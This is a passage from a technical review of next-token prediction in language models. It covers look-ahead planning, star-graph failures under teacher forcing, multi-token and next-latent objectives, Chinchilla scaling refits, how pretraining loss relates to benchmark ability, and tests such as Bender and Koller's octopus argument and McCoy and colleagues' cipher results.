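The terms with j = i improve the computation at position i for predicting the next token, while those with j > i improve it for predicting later tokens. A text with 1,000 predictions has 1,000 terms of the first kind and 499,500 of the second, though many of those may be tiny.

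In pretraining, the next input is always the token that came next in the text, whatever the model predicted, so a prediction cannot affect later inputs or later losses. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for preparing for later text, but not for steering the text towards something easier to predict. Suppose a story continues half the time with a routine event and half the time with a surprising one that makes the rest harder to predict. A model that always wrote the routine event would have easier text to predict afterwards, but the loss still trains it to give each event a probability of one half. Reinforcement learning can reward steering, because the model's own tokens become its later inputs, and training on a score given at the end can change which tokens it picks at the start.

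### Preparation or by-product

Researchers can often read something about later tokens from a model's activations. *Your LLM Knows the Future*, a 2025 paper, observes that ordinary next-token models hold a large amount of this information, and uses small additions to a model to make it output several tokens at once. But the information may be a by-product of predicting the next token. For example, recognising that a text is a recipe helps a model predict the next word, and also happens to be useful for predicting the next fifty.

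Wu, Morris and Levine call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The alternative is pre-caching, in which a network computes something it doesn't need at the current position because it will be useful later. To distinguish the two, they trained "myopic" transformers, deleting every term with j > i from the gradient. Later positions could still use earlier activations, but training never adjusted those activations to improve predictions at later positions.

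The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. The network reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the latest one, but occasionally has to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten and output the sum. Computing that function ten times at once is hard, so the network does better if it computes the function as each number arrives and stores the result. The normal transformer learned to do this even when the sum was needed at only 1% of positions, so that about 90% of the stored results were never used. Its scaled error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic transformer and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

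On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues concluded that models of this size mostly leave breadcrumbs, meaning that the features they compute to predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. However, the gap grew with scale in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the training sequences were only 64 tokens long, which leaves few later tokens to prepare for. The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence about today's far larger models.

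Even simple circuits can depend on pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues, whose Othello results appeared earlier, trained two-layer transformers on strings of random tokens followed by whichever token had most often come after "A". To solve this task, a network has to mark each position that follows an "A", although the mark doesn't help it predict the next random token. Myopic networks never learned the task.

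How far ahead a network prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that on strings generated by a formal grammar, the computation before the first output token mostly concerned the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, that computation held a relatively large amount of information about later tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

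The clearest example of look-ahead in a large model comes from writing rhymes. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku on its Transformer Circuits Thread. Its researchers decomposed the model's activations into features, internal patterns that each respond to a recognisable concept. In one couplet, the second line ended in "rabbit", and features for that word were active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. These features promoted others that lead to phrases such as "like a", and so helped build a sentence in which "rabbit" would fit.

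When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model reworded the line to suit another rhyme, "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was completing 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line no longer rhymes, but it is well formed and leads up to the injected word.

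The intervention changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which is much stronger evidence of planning than a successful probe. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as qualitative and proposes simpler measures of planning for rhymes and question answering. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so the study can't show how much of the planning came from pretraining.

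### A plan that true prefixes hide

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that needs look-ahead and on which next-token training fails completely. The graph is a star, with several separate arms leading out from a centre. Take one with centre 5 and two arms, 5→7→3→9 and 5→4→8→2. The network receives the connections in random order:

8→2, 5→7, 3→9, 5→4, 7→3, 4→8

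The model also receives the start, 5, and the goal, 2, and has to output the path 5, 4, 8, 2. The only real decision is whether to go to 4 or 7 first. The easy way to decide is to work backwards from 2, since only 8 leads to 2, only 4 leads to 8, and 4 is next to the start.

In training, however, the network predicts each node with the true earlier nodes in its input, a practice called teacher forcing. It can predict 8 by looking up the connection that begins with 4, and 2 by looking up the one that begins with 8, without using the goal. The network learns this shortcut quickly, and then only the choice between 4 and 7 provides a training signal.

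That signal is hard to learn from because a partly correct method doesn't reduce the loss. If tracing the arm takes five steps and each step has ten candidate operations, there are 100,000 combinations, and nearly all of them predict the first node no better than chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved, under assumptions like these, that the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

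The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 graphs until the networks fitted every training example. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would, roughly 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five. To check for the shortcut, they supplied a random first node, and the networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

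Two changes to the training confirmed the explanation. Networks trained to write the path backwards, from goal to start, learned the task even from scratch, because each node then follows from the one before. In "teacherless" training, dummy tokens replaced the true path in the input, so the network had to predict every node from the graph alone. This was usually too hard for the networks to learn, but on some of the easier graphs they learned it and solved new graphs correctly.

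Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction poses the same problem. An author may need to settle the backstory before writing the opening conflict, but a model that sees both while predicting the resolution can fit it by simple deduction. They have not tested this, and Claude's rhymes show that models can learn some plans of this kind, possibly because the words in the middle of a line already depend a little on the rhyme to come, so a partial plan improves several predictions. In the star graph, the plan affects only one token, and a partial plan does not help predict it.

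*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu et al., 2025), a follow-up on open-ended tasks, found a milder failure. One of its four tasks abstracts from puns such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", where the punchline comes last but the writer has to think of it first. The network learns a hidden family tree from examples that name two siblings and then their parent, and has to produce new examples. The efficient method is to pick a parent and then two of its children. But a network that sees both siblings when it predicts the parent can look up the parent they share, so it never learns to pick the parent first. Instead it has to learn, pair by pair, which siblings go together. With 100 parents and 50 children each, that means about 250,000 pairs, compared with 5,000 parent–child links.

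The researchers scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. Adding a teacherless objective when fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model raised the score on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on two of them. The models trained only on next-token prediction scored lower mainly because they repeated training examples. Unlike the star graph task, these tasks can be learned by next-token training with enough data. The effect was much weaker on real text. On one news summarisation dataset, larger models trained with the extra objective wrote slightly more varied summaries of the same quality. On another, the difference was not always noticeable.

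### Training on more than the next token

If training on true prefixes keeps a model from learning to plan, one remedy is to train it to predict tokens further ahead, before it has seen the ones in between. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) gave a transformer several output heads, each predicting a token at a different distance, and added up their losses. They compared it with next-token models that had the same number of parameters and the same training data.

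Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of 300 million to 13 billion parameters on at least 91 billion tokens of code, with extra heads that predict later tokens. The smallest model did worse with the extra heads, but the largest solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two tests of short programming tasks. At 7 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, predicting four tokens raised the share of MBPP problems solved on the first attempt from 30.0% to 33.8%. With a trillion tokens, the gain shrank to 2.4 points on MBPP and disappeared on HumanEval. On ordinary language, multiple-choice scores did not improve, and a gain in mathematics at 200 billion tokens became a loss at 500 billion. Gloeckle and colleagues argue that multiple-choice tests are poor measures of how well a model generates text.

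The future token that matters may lie well beyond the few tokens that extra heads can predict. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) therefore train a single extra head to predict a summary of the future. One version lists the tokens in a long stretch of upcoming text, in no particular order. The other is the internal state of a second model that reads the text from right to left. That state tends to keep only the information that helps to predict the current token.

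On star graphs with two arms, training with the list of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy, while next-token and multi-token training both failed to generalise. The right-to-left summary worked better when many of the upcoming tokens were irrelevant. Mahajan and colleagues also pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 250 billion tokens and 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens. On mathematics and coding benchmarks, the right-to-left version beat next-token training and two forms of multi-token prediction, including the one used in DeepSeek-V3, by up to 5%. All the methods used the same data, but the right-to-left version also needs computing power to train the second model.

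A third approach trains the network to predict its own next internal state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small network that takes a transformer's final activations at one position, plus the next token, and predicts the activations at the next position. They prove that if these predictions and the next-token predictions are both perfect, the activations at each position must be a belief state. Standard training doesn't guarantee this, because attention can look up earlier tokens directly, so the network doesn't have to summarise them.

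The method solved nearly 100% of star graphs in all three shapes they tried. They also tested it on Countdown, where a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50 by calculating 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. Models without a plan tended to make early calculations that put the target out of reach, and then wrote a false final equation. The table compares the three objectives. The extra predictions reached eight steps ahead in the first two rows and two steps in the last two.

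| Measure | Next token | Multi-token | Next latent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown problems solved | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Valid taxi routes despite random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Average accuracy on eight language benchmarks | 58.82% | 58.69% | 59.21% |
| Perplexity on educational web text (lower is better) | 10.52 | 11.00 | 10.88 |

The language models in the last two rows had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Teoh and colleagues describe their gain in average accuracy as modest and inconsistent across tasks. Training models to look further ahead helped a great deal on problems built to require it, but hardly at all on the language benchmarks, and it made next-token predictions slightly worse. These experiments cannot show whether most text rarely requires this kind of planning or ordinary pretraining already teaches much of what is required.

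### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun's best-known objection concerns how models generate text. If each token has a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that an answer of L tokens contains no mistake is

(1 − ε)^L

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains no errors is about 13% at 200 tokens and about 0.004% at 1,000 tokens. By this argument, long answers will almost certainly go wrong, and a better model only fails later.

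The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. An average error rate of 1% could also come from a model that gets 99 answers in 100 entirely right and every token of the other one wrong, and then the chance of an error would not depend on the answer's length. Real errors fall between these two cases. Many tokens are nearly certain once the approach is set, so most of the risk lies in a few choices.

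The formula also assumes that only one answer is right and that a mistake is final. Most questions have many acceptable answers, and a model can correct a mistake later in its text. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that if a model predicts well at each step, a program that checks the model's output and backtracks can still recover the right answer. Cao and Vempala's theorem is also evidence against the idea that next-token training must fail on long documents, since the network size the theorem requires does not grow with document length.

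Errors can also accumulate faster than if they were independent, because a model in use reads its own mistakes, and one mistake can make the next more likely. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this mismatch between training and use, known as exposure bias, as a source of cascading errors. The rate at which errors accumulate therefore has to be measured, not just derived from the formula. In the star graph, the network fails at its first decision, so the failure doesn't depend on accumulated errors.

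### Language models and world models on one continuum

As an alternative, LeCun proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts an internal summary of a future observation, given an action. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that this differs from a language model only in degree. Formally, a world model has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule that gives the next state. A language model fits this definition if the state is the text so far, the action is choosing a token, and the rule is to append it. On this view, multi-token, future-summary and next-latent prediction lie between next-token prediction and JEPA.

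The definition does little to support the world-modelling reading, since a table of word frequencies that generates text would also satisfy it. Dubois concedes that the rule is trivial and that all the interest is in how the model chooses tokens. His evidence that language models represent more than text comes from results such as Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

The continuum is more useful for comparing the data each method needs. The first four methods can train on internet text, of which Dubois estimates there are about 10¹³ tokens. JEPA needs records of what someone observed, what they did and what they observed next, and he estimates there are about 10⁹ such samples. A developer can therefore move part of the way towards LeCun's proposal while still training on the internet text that made language models work.

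Predicting internal states also has a disadvantage when more than one outcome is possible. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a network trained to minimise squared error predicts the middle, where the ball never goes. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) formalises this objection and argues that a world model has to put the randomness back at every step. Cross-entropy training avoids the problem because the model gives each outcome its own probability. Teoh and colleagues' method largely avoids it too, because the network receives the next token before it predicts the next state.

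Others still see a difference in kind between predicting observations and modelling the states behind them. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) attributes invalid actions and failures to track states to the training objective, which predicts only observations. But it also reports extracting a working simulator from text, and it warns against treating its results as a general verdict on language models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes a middle position, holding that next-token training on varied data may teach a model how actions change the world, and that further training on records of actions and their results improves this knowledge.

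### Loss, prefixes and architecture

The star-graph failure occurs because gradient descent doesn't find the plan, even though planning gives the lowest loss. With two arms, a network that plans has a loss of zero, while one that guesses the first node and gets the rest right has a loss of 1 bit per path. The extra objectives support this explanation. Given enough capacity, the best next-token predictions are the same with or without an extra head, so any improvement has to come from what the network learns during training.

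Training on true prefixes causes the failure only in combination with certain token orders, since the networks that wrote the path backwards also trained on true prefixes and succeeded. The failure is a risk when text states a decision before the steps that justify it and the later tokens are easy to predict from that decision. A worked solution that gives its reasoning first avoids this because each step builds on the one before. Exposure bias results more directly from training on true prefixes, and training a model on its own outputs addresses it.

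Architecture doesn't explain the star graph failure well, because Mamba failed in the same way as the transformers. It better explains why a transformer may track the state of a process incoherently, since attention lets the model consult the whole history without having to keep a summary. A different training signal can reduce even this tendency, since adding next-latent prediction to the same architecture made the taxi networks more consistent.

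## Measurements on large models of whether lower loss means more ability

Adding next-latent prediction to the training objective helped networks plan but made language models slightly worse at predicting web text, so ability can improve while loss gets worse. Developers still judge pretraining mainly by the loss, because benchmark scores usually rise as it falls. The compression reading implies that two models with the same loss on the same text will be about equally able, a stricter claim that researchers have tested on models with billions of parameters.

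### The scaling law and its constants

In 2022 the DeepMind team that built Chinchilla trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their final losses:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^a is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss due to limited data. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E.

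The team's constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the fit using 240 of the data points, which they recovered from a chart in the 2022 paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. The losses in the table use natural logarithms.

| Constant | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
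| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.921 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens for each of its 70 billion parameters, or 1.4 trillion in all. With the 2024 constants, N^a is about 5,915 and D^b about 27,740, so the predicted loss is

1.8172 + 482.01/5,915 + 2,085.43/27,740 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

This is about 2.85 bits per token. A model with twice as many parameters and the same data would have a size term of 0.0640 instead of 0.0815, which lowers the predicted loss to about 1.956 nats per token.

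The error arose because the 2022 team's fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. The paper also printed b as 0.28, and this rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The two fits' predictions for Chinchilla differ by only 0.05, but the 2022 constants imply training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio the team used. A later stress test, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), also confirmed the original guidance on dividing computing power between model size and data.

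The formula itself is only approximately right. It implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found in a large collection of training runs that extra data helps larger models more. They corrected the formula with one more constant, k:

loss = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

If k is 1, this is the 2022 formula. Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to smaller runs and used them to predict the largest ones. On runs from their own laboratory, the 2022 formula was off by 5.2% on average and the new one by 0.7%. On a second collection, the error on the largest runs fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. A 5% error on a loss of 2 is 0.1, about two-thirds of what limited model size and data add to Chinchilla's predicted loss.

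### What the constant E estimates

Researchers usually interpret E as the text's entropy per token, because a perfect model's loss would equal that entropy. In the corrected fit, E makes up 92% of Chinchilla's predicted loss, so further scaling could lower the loss by at most 0.157. With the 2022 constants, this estimated limit was 0.227, so the correction reduced it by almost a third.

Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, but this assumes that the formula still holds for models far larger than any in the data. E also depends on the mixture of text, how it is split into tokens, and the amount of context. In one of the collections that Videau and colleagues used, every model was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the E fitted to those runs is at best the lowest loss a predictor could reach with that much context.

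Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss per character falls as a model reads more of a text. On web pages and Wikipedia, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters. On poetry, it was much higher and seemed to level off. The researchers warn that the differences between genres may partly reflect what the models had trained on.

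Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, extended such measurements to books and scientific papers of about 131,000 tokens. The loss kept falling as the context grew, with no sign of a plateau. Each doubling of the context reduced the loss by roughly four-fifths as much as the previous doubling. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the remaining reductions would total about four times the latest one. But nobody knows whether it continues, so the entropy of text with unlimited context remains unknown.

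Even a reliable value of E would be an average, so it would not show which tokens are unpredictable. A model's loss on a single token cannot show this either, because it combines the uncertainty of the text with the model's own error. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, tried to estimate the text's uncertainty at each token. In their system, an encoder compresses a whole passage into a short summary, and a decoder uses the summary to help predict the passage one token at a time. The passage's score is the size of the summary plus the decoder's loss. The estimate for a token is the score of the passage that ends with it minus the score of the passage that stops just before it.

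Badger and Neligeorge compared these estimates with the losses of an ordinary language model that compressed the text about equally well overall. The R² was only 0.33, so two methods can give nearly the same total but very different values for individual tokens. They also trained a network to predict the estimates. It did well when given the token itself (R² of 0.92) but poorly when given only the preceding text (R² of 0.37). Judging in advance how predictable the next token will be is evidently hard in itself. Their models had at most 250 million parameters, and each estimate is the difference between two imperfect measurements, so these figures don't establish how much of the loss on any token is irreducible.

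### Loss and benchmark scores across models

The best-known evidence that lower loss means more ability comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. They collected recent text to match each area, using web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python code from GitHub for coding, and mathematics papers for mathematics. They measured each model's loss on this text in bits per character, because per-token losses aren't comparable between models that divide text into different tokens. All the models had the same amount of context, and none had been post-trained.

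The average benchmark score fell in almost a straight line as bits per character rose. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area, where −1 would mean a perfect straight line. Scores typically differed from the line by 3.1 percentage points. Only the general-purpose models were run on all the tests, so the overall correlation uses at most 19 of the 31 models.

How closely loss and ability correlated depended on the text used to measure the loss, so no single loss tracks every ability equally well. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with the loss on code. On MMLU, a test that draws on exams and textbooks, it strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when they measured the loss on textbooks instead of web pages.

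Alibaba's Qwen models scored above the line in mathematics, and a statistical check suggested that their pretraining data contained material from two of the tests. Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics fit, which is reasonable because memorised answers are not mathematical ability. But the fit therefore excludes models whose training may have broken the link between loss and score.

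Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the comparison with newer coding models and found no clear correlation on the original three Python benchmarks. They suspected that some models' pretraining data included benchmark-style material and that other models scored lower because their answers were badly formatted. They therefore trained every model briefly on the same 4,995 examples to teach it the expected format, then tested it on a wider set of tasks in several programming languages, including code repair and explanation.

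Bits per character correlated with performance again, at −0.956, but this time with the logarithm of the score. This relationship is a curve on which equal reductions in loss multiply the score by equal factors. If one reduction raises a score from 20% to 30%, an equal second reduction raises it to 45%, whereas a straight line would give 40%. The fit error was 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for a straight line, but the first is on a logarithmic scale, so the two may not be directly comparable. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. The curve must eventually flatten, because no score can exceed 100%.

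The relationship between loss and scores was less regular on individual tasks than on their average. The fit was poor for SQL, a database language, and for code repair, where the test cases were few and hard. McEval, a test that covers many programming languages, showed no usable relationship. Some Qwen models scored below 10% because they followed their answers with long stretches of repetition and meaningless characters. OpenCoder's 1.5-billion-parameter model clearly beat the 8-billion-parameter version, solely because of its results in C and C++. Even an accurate forecast of the loss would not have predicted either result.

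These correlations are good evidence that loss is a useful indicator of ability, but weaker evidence that lowering the loss by any method would raise ability. More parameters, more data and better data all tend to improve both loss and ability. The models that Huang and colleagues tested varied in architecture, tokens and data, which makes the pattern more impressive. But the models' developers had all pretrained them to predict text, and none had tried to improve loss or ability while holding the other fixed. To separate loss from ability, researchers have to compare models with the same loss.

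### Equal loss and unequal ability

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained two transformers on artificial sentences from a random grammar, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained one normally and gave the other an extra objective designed to make it worse at later tasks without raising its pretraining loss. The two reached losses of 3.204 and 3.206. To test what each network had learned, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify hidden grammatical symbols from its internal activations. The classifier was right 89.9% of the time with the normal network and 83.1% with the other.

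Liu and colleagues also considered a look-up table that returns the exact probability of every token, and so has the lowest possible loss. A classifier given only these probabilities reached 71.2% accuracy, less than one given the ordinary network's activations. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones with the same loss, and accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

Their explanation is that training drifts towards flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. They proved that the randomness of training on small batches causes this drift once the loss is at its minimum. In their experiments, networks at flatter minima transferred better. These networks predicted a hidden token from the text on both sides, rather than the next token, and were close to the lowest possible loss on very simple data. Large language models are not in that position,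 so the experiments show that networks with equal loss can differ in how well they transfer, but not how often they do.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, found a similar effect in next-token models with up to 3 billion parameters. Pretraining text comes from many sources, and training minimises the average loss over all of them. Two models can have the same average loss even if one has parameters closer to the best ones for each individual source. Chen and colleagues argue that the model with the closer parameters should also be closer to what a new task requires.

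Their method, Nexus, changes how training calculates each update. Ordinary training adds up the gradients from several batches, all calculated at the same parameter values. Nexus takes a small step on a copy of the model after each batch and uses the copy's total movement as the update. Each gradient is calculated at the parameter values the copy reached after the previous batch, which favours changes that help several batches at once. The table compares Nexus with AdamW, a standard optimiser, at 3 billion parameters. In the first two columns, the step size stayed constant for most of training and then fell; in the last two, it fell gradually along a cosine curve.

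| Measure | AdamW, constant | Nexus, constant | AdamW, cosine | Nexus, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 | 1.526 | 1.528 |
| Average loss on benchmarks | 1.633 | 1.601 | 1.572 | 1.541 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 32% | 40% | 32% | 41% |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 37.1% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 43.4% |

The average loss on the benchmarks fell by about 0.03 under both schedules, while the pretraining loss hardly changed. This is steadier evidence than the more striking 15-point gain on GSM8K, which disappeared under the cosine schedule. The advantage in average score also grew with size, from 0.8 points at the smallest scale to 3.2 at the largest.

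The table also supports the usual view that lower loss means more ability. Switching AdamW from the constant schedule to the cosine one lowered its pretraining loss by 0.08 and raised its average score by 3.9 points, slightly more than Nexus gained at nearly equal loss. However, its MATH500 score did not improve. Chen and colleagues also tried Muon, a newer optimiser, and found that it had the same curve of benchmark loss against pretraining loss as AdamW. Changing the optimiser therefore does not normally change this relationship, and Nexus did so because its designers intended it to.

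### What an average over tokens hides

Brown and colleagues objected that the pretraining loss weights every token equally. Most of this loss comes from uncertainty that users care little about, such as which of several suitable words a writer chose. A skill that affects few tokens can therefore appear or vanish while the average loss barely changes.

Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a calculation, and learning to calculate raises the probability a model gives the right result from 2% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls from 3.91 to 0.11, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.00038, about a tenth of the difference that Chen and colleagues treated as negligible. If a twentieth of all tokens belong to cookie notices and similar boilerplate, lowering the loss on those from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the average by 0.01, about 26 times as much as learning to calculate does.

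The effect is stronger when a task needs several correct steps. If a problem requires ten calculations and the model gets each right with a probability of 90%, it solves the whole problem 35% of the time. At 98% per calculation, it solves the problem 82% of the time. The improvement from 90% to 98% lowers the average loss by less than 0.00001, which is too little to notice on a loss curve.

The Nexus results fit this account. Under the constant schedule, the loss on MMLU fell by 0.086, while the pretraining loss fell by 0.004. If text like MMLU made up 1% of the pretraining data, this improvement would have lowered the average loss by less than 0.001. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of mathematics in the data from 10% to 70%, the benefit of Nexus shrank in mathematics but grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points on general knowledge. The method apparently helps most with material that has little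 weight in the average loss.

One remedy would be to subtract the irreducible part of each token's loss, but Badger and Neligeorge's estimates of it are too uncertain for this. A simpler remedy is to measure the loss on text that resembles the task, as Huang and colleagues did. That loss still doesn't measure how a model spreads its probability over whole answers, and the coverage principle's graph experiment showed that coverage can worsen while the loss improves.

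Loss can still correlate strongly with ability because scaling up usually improves many kinds of prediction together. A larger model gets better at predicting both boilerplate and arithmetic, so its average loss falls as its arithmetic improves, even though arithmetic contributes almost nothing to that average. A developer who changes only the size of a model or the amount of data can therefore expect a lower loss to bring higher scores on most tasks. If the optimiser, the objective or the mixture of text changes as well, the model may get better at predicting some kinds of token relative to others, and only tests of the abilities themselves can show whether the better predictor is also the more able model. The compression reading's prediction about equal losses holds as a rule of thumb for models trained in similar ways, but loss does not define ability.

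## Behavioural tests that show the marks of the training text

If the imitation reading is right, a model should do worse on problems that are rare in its training text than on common ones that are equally hard. Researchers can test this by counting a model's errors on both kinds of problem, without looking inside the network.

### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known argument for the imitation reading in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Meaning in this sense involves something outside language, but training text contains only form. They conclude that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

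Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it detects statistical patterns well and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes smoothly. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

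Part of this argument is about reference. The octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects, and good text output would not prove that it could. Bender and Koller accept this consequence, writing that if systems trained only on text came to translate as accurately as supervised ones, this would mean that accurate translation does not require understanding.

The rest of the argument is about behaviour, and evidence can refute it. Bender and Koller expect the octopus's messages to eventually differ from those of a speaker who knows the world, because people keep finding new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It never produced "eight", and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. They were wrong, because the 3-billion-parameter models that Chen and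 colleagues pretrained for their Nexus experiments solved up to 60% of a set of school mathematics problems.

Othello-GPT has no access to a physical board, but it handles new games by tracking the position. It was therefore a mistake to assume that a learner without access to what its symbols refer to has only a stock of remembered replies. Bender and Koller came close to this point when they discussed a model trained on Java code. They conceded that public code includes unit tests, which pair a program's input with the expected output, but thought that a learner could use them only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. Next-token training already rewards using them, because working out what the program does is a good way to predict the expected output.

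The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly about harms such as bias and fluent misinformation. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by how they tend to combine and without reference to meaning. On this account, the text seems coherent because readers look for intent in anything fluent. The paper also argues that a language model's text cannot rest on any model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Othello-GPT learned to represent the board even though its training data, transcripts of Othello games, did not include that either. This result does not bear on the paper's claim about communicative intent.

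### Predicting errors from the training objective

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the way language models are trained to predict how well they would perform on different tasks. They expected models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same complexity, and better when the correct answer is likely text. They also expected the likelihood of the input to matter, but less.

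The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

When a model decodes a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the first factor should determine the answer. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly can only estimate that factor roughly, and the second can then change the answer. Suppose the correct decoding of a sentence ends "a bridge of their owl". If the model's estimate favours "owl" over "own" by 100 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times more likely in that context, the combined odds favour "own" by 10 to 1. If the estimate favours "owl" by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds favour "owl" by 10 to 1. GPT-4 wrote "own" when it decoded this sentence.

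McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The table gives some of GPT-4's results. The unlikely sentences were ordinary ones with some words replaced and the order scrambled.

| Task | Common or likely version | Accuracy | Rare or unlikely version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
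| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Calculate a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Decode a shift of 13 | Likely sentence | 51% | Unlikely sentence | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likely sentence | 97% | Unlikely sentence | 53% |

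A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common in web text, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. With a shift of 10, some of its answers had almost nothing to do with the message, and one was the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. When it sorted lists of numbers, its accuracy was nearly the same for ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), which are about equally common in text. When it counted the words in a list, its accuracy followed how often the correct number appears in web text more closely than how large the number is.

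A person who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2, so GPT-4 was evidently not applying a general rule for shifting letters. The imitation reading predicts this. But GPT-4 did more than recall text. It decoded news sentences that had probably never appeared online in encoded form, so it had learned which letter stands for which under a shift of 13.

McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models cannot do them. They mostly asked for an immediate answer, and note that prompting the models to work step by step can raise accuracy substantially. Both models had also been post-trained, so the results do not isolate the effect of pretraining.

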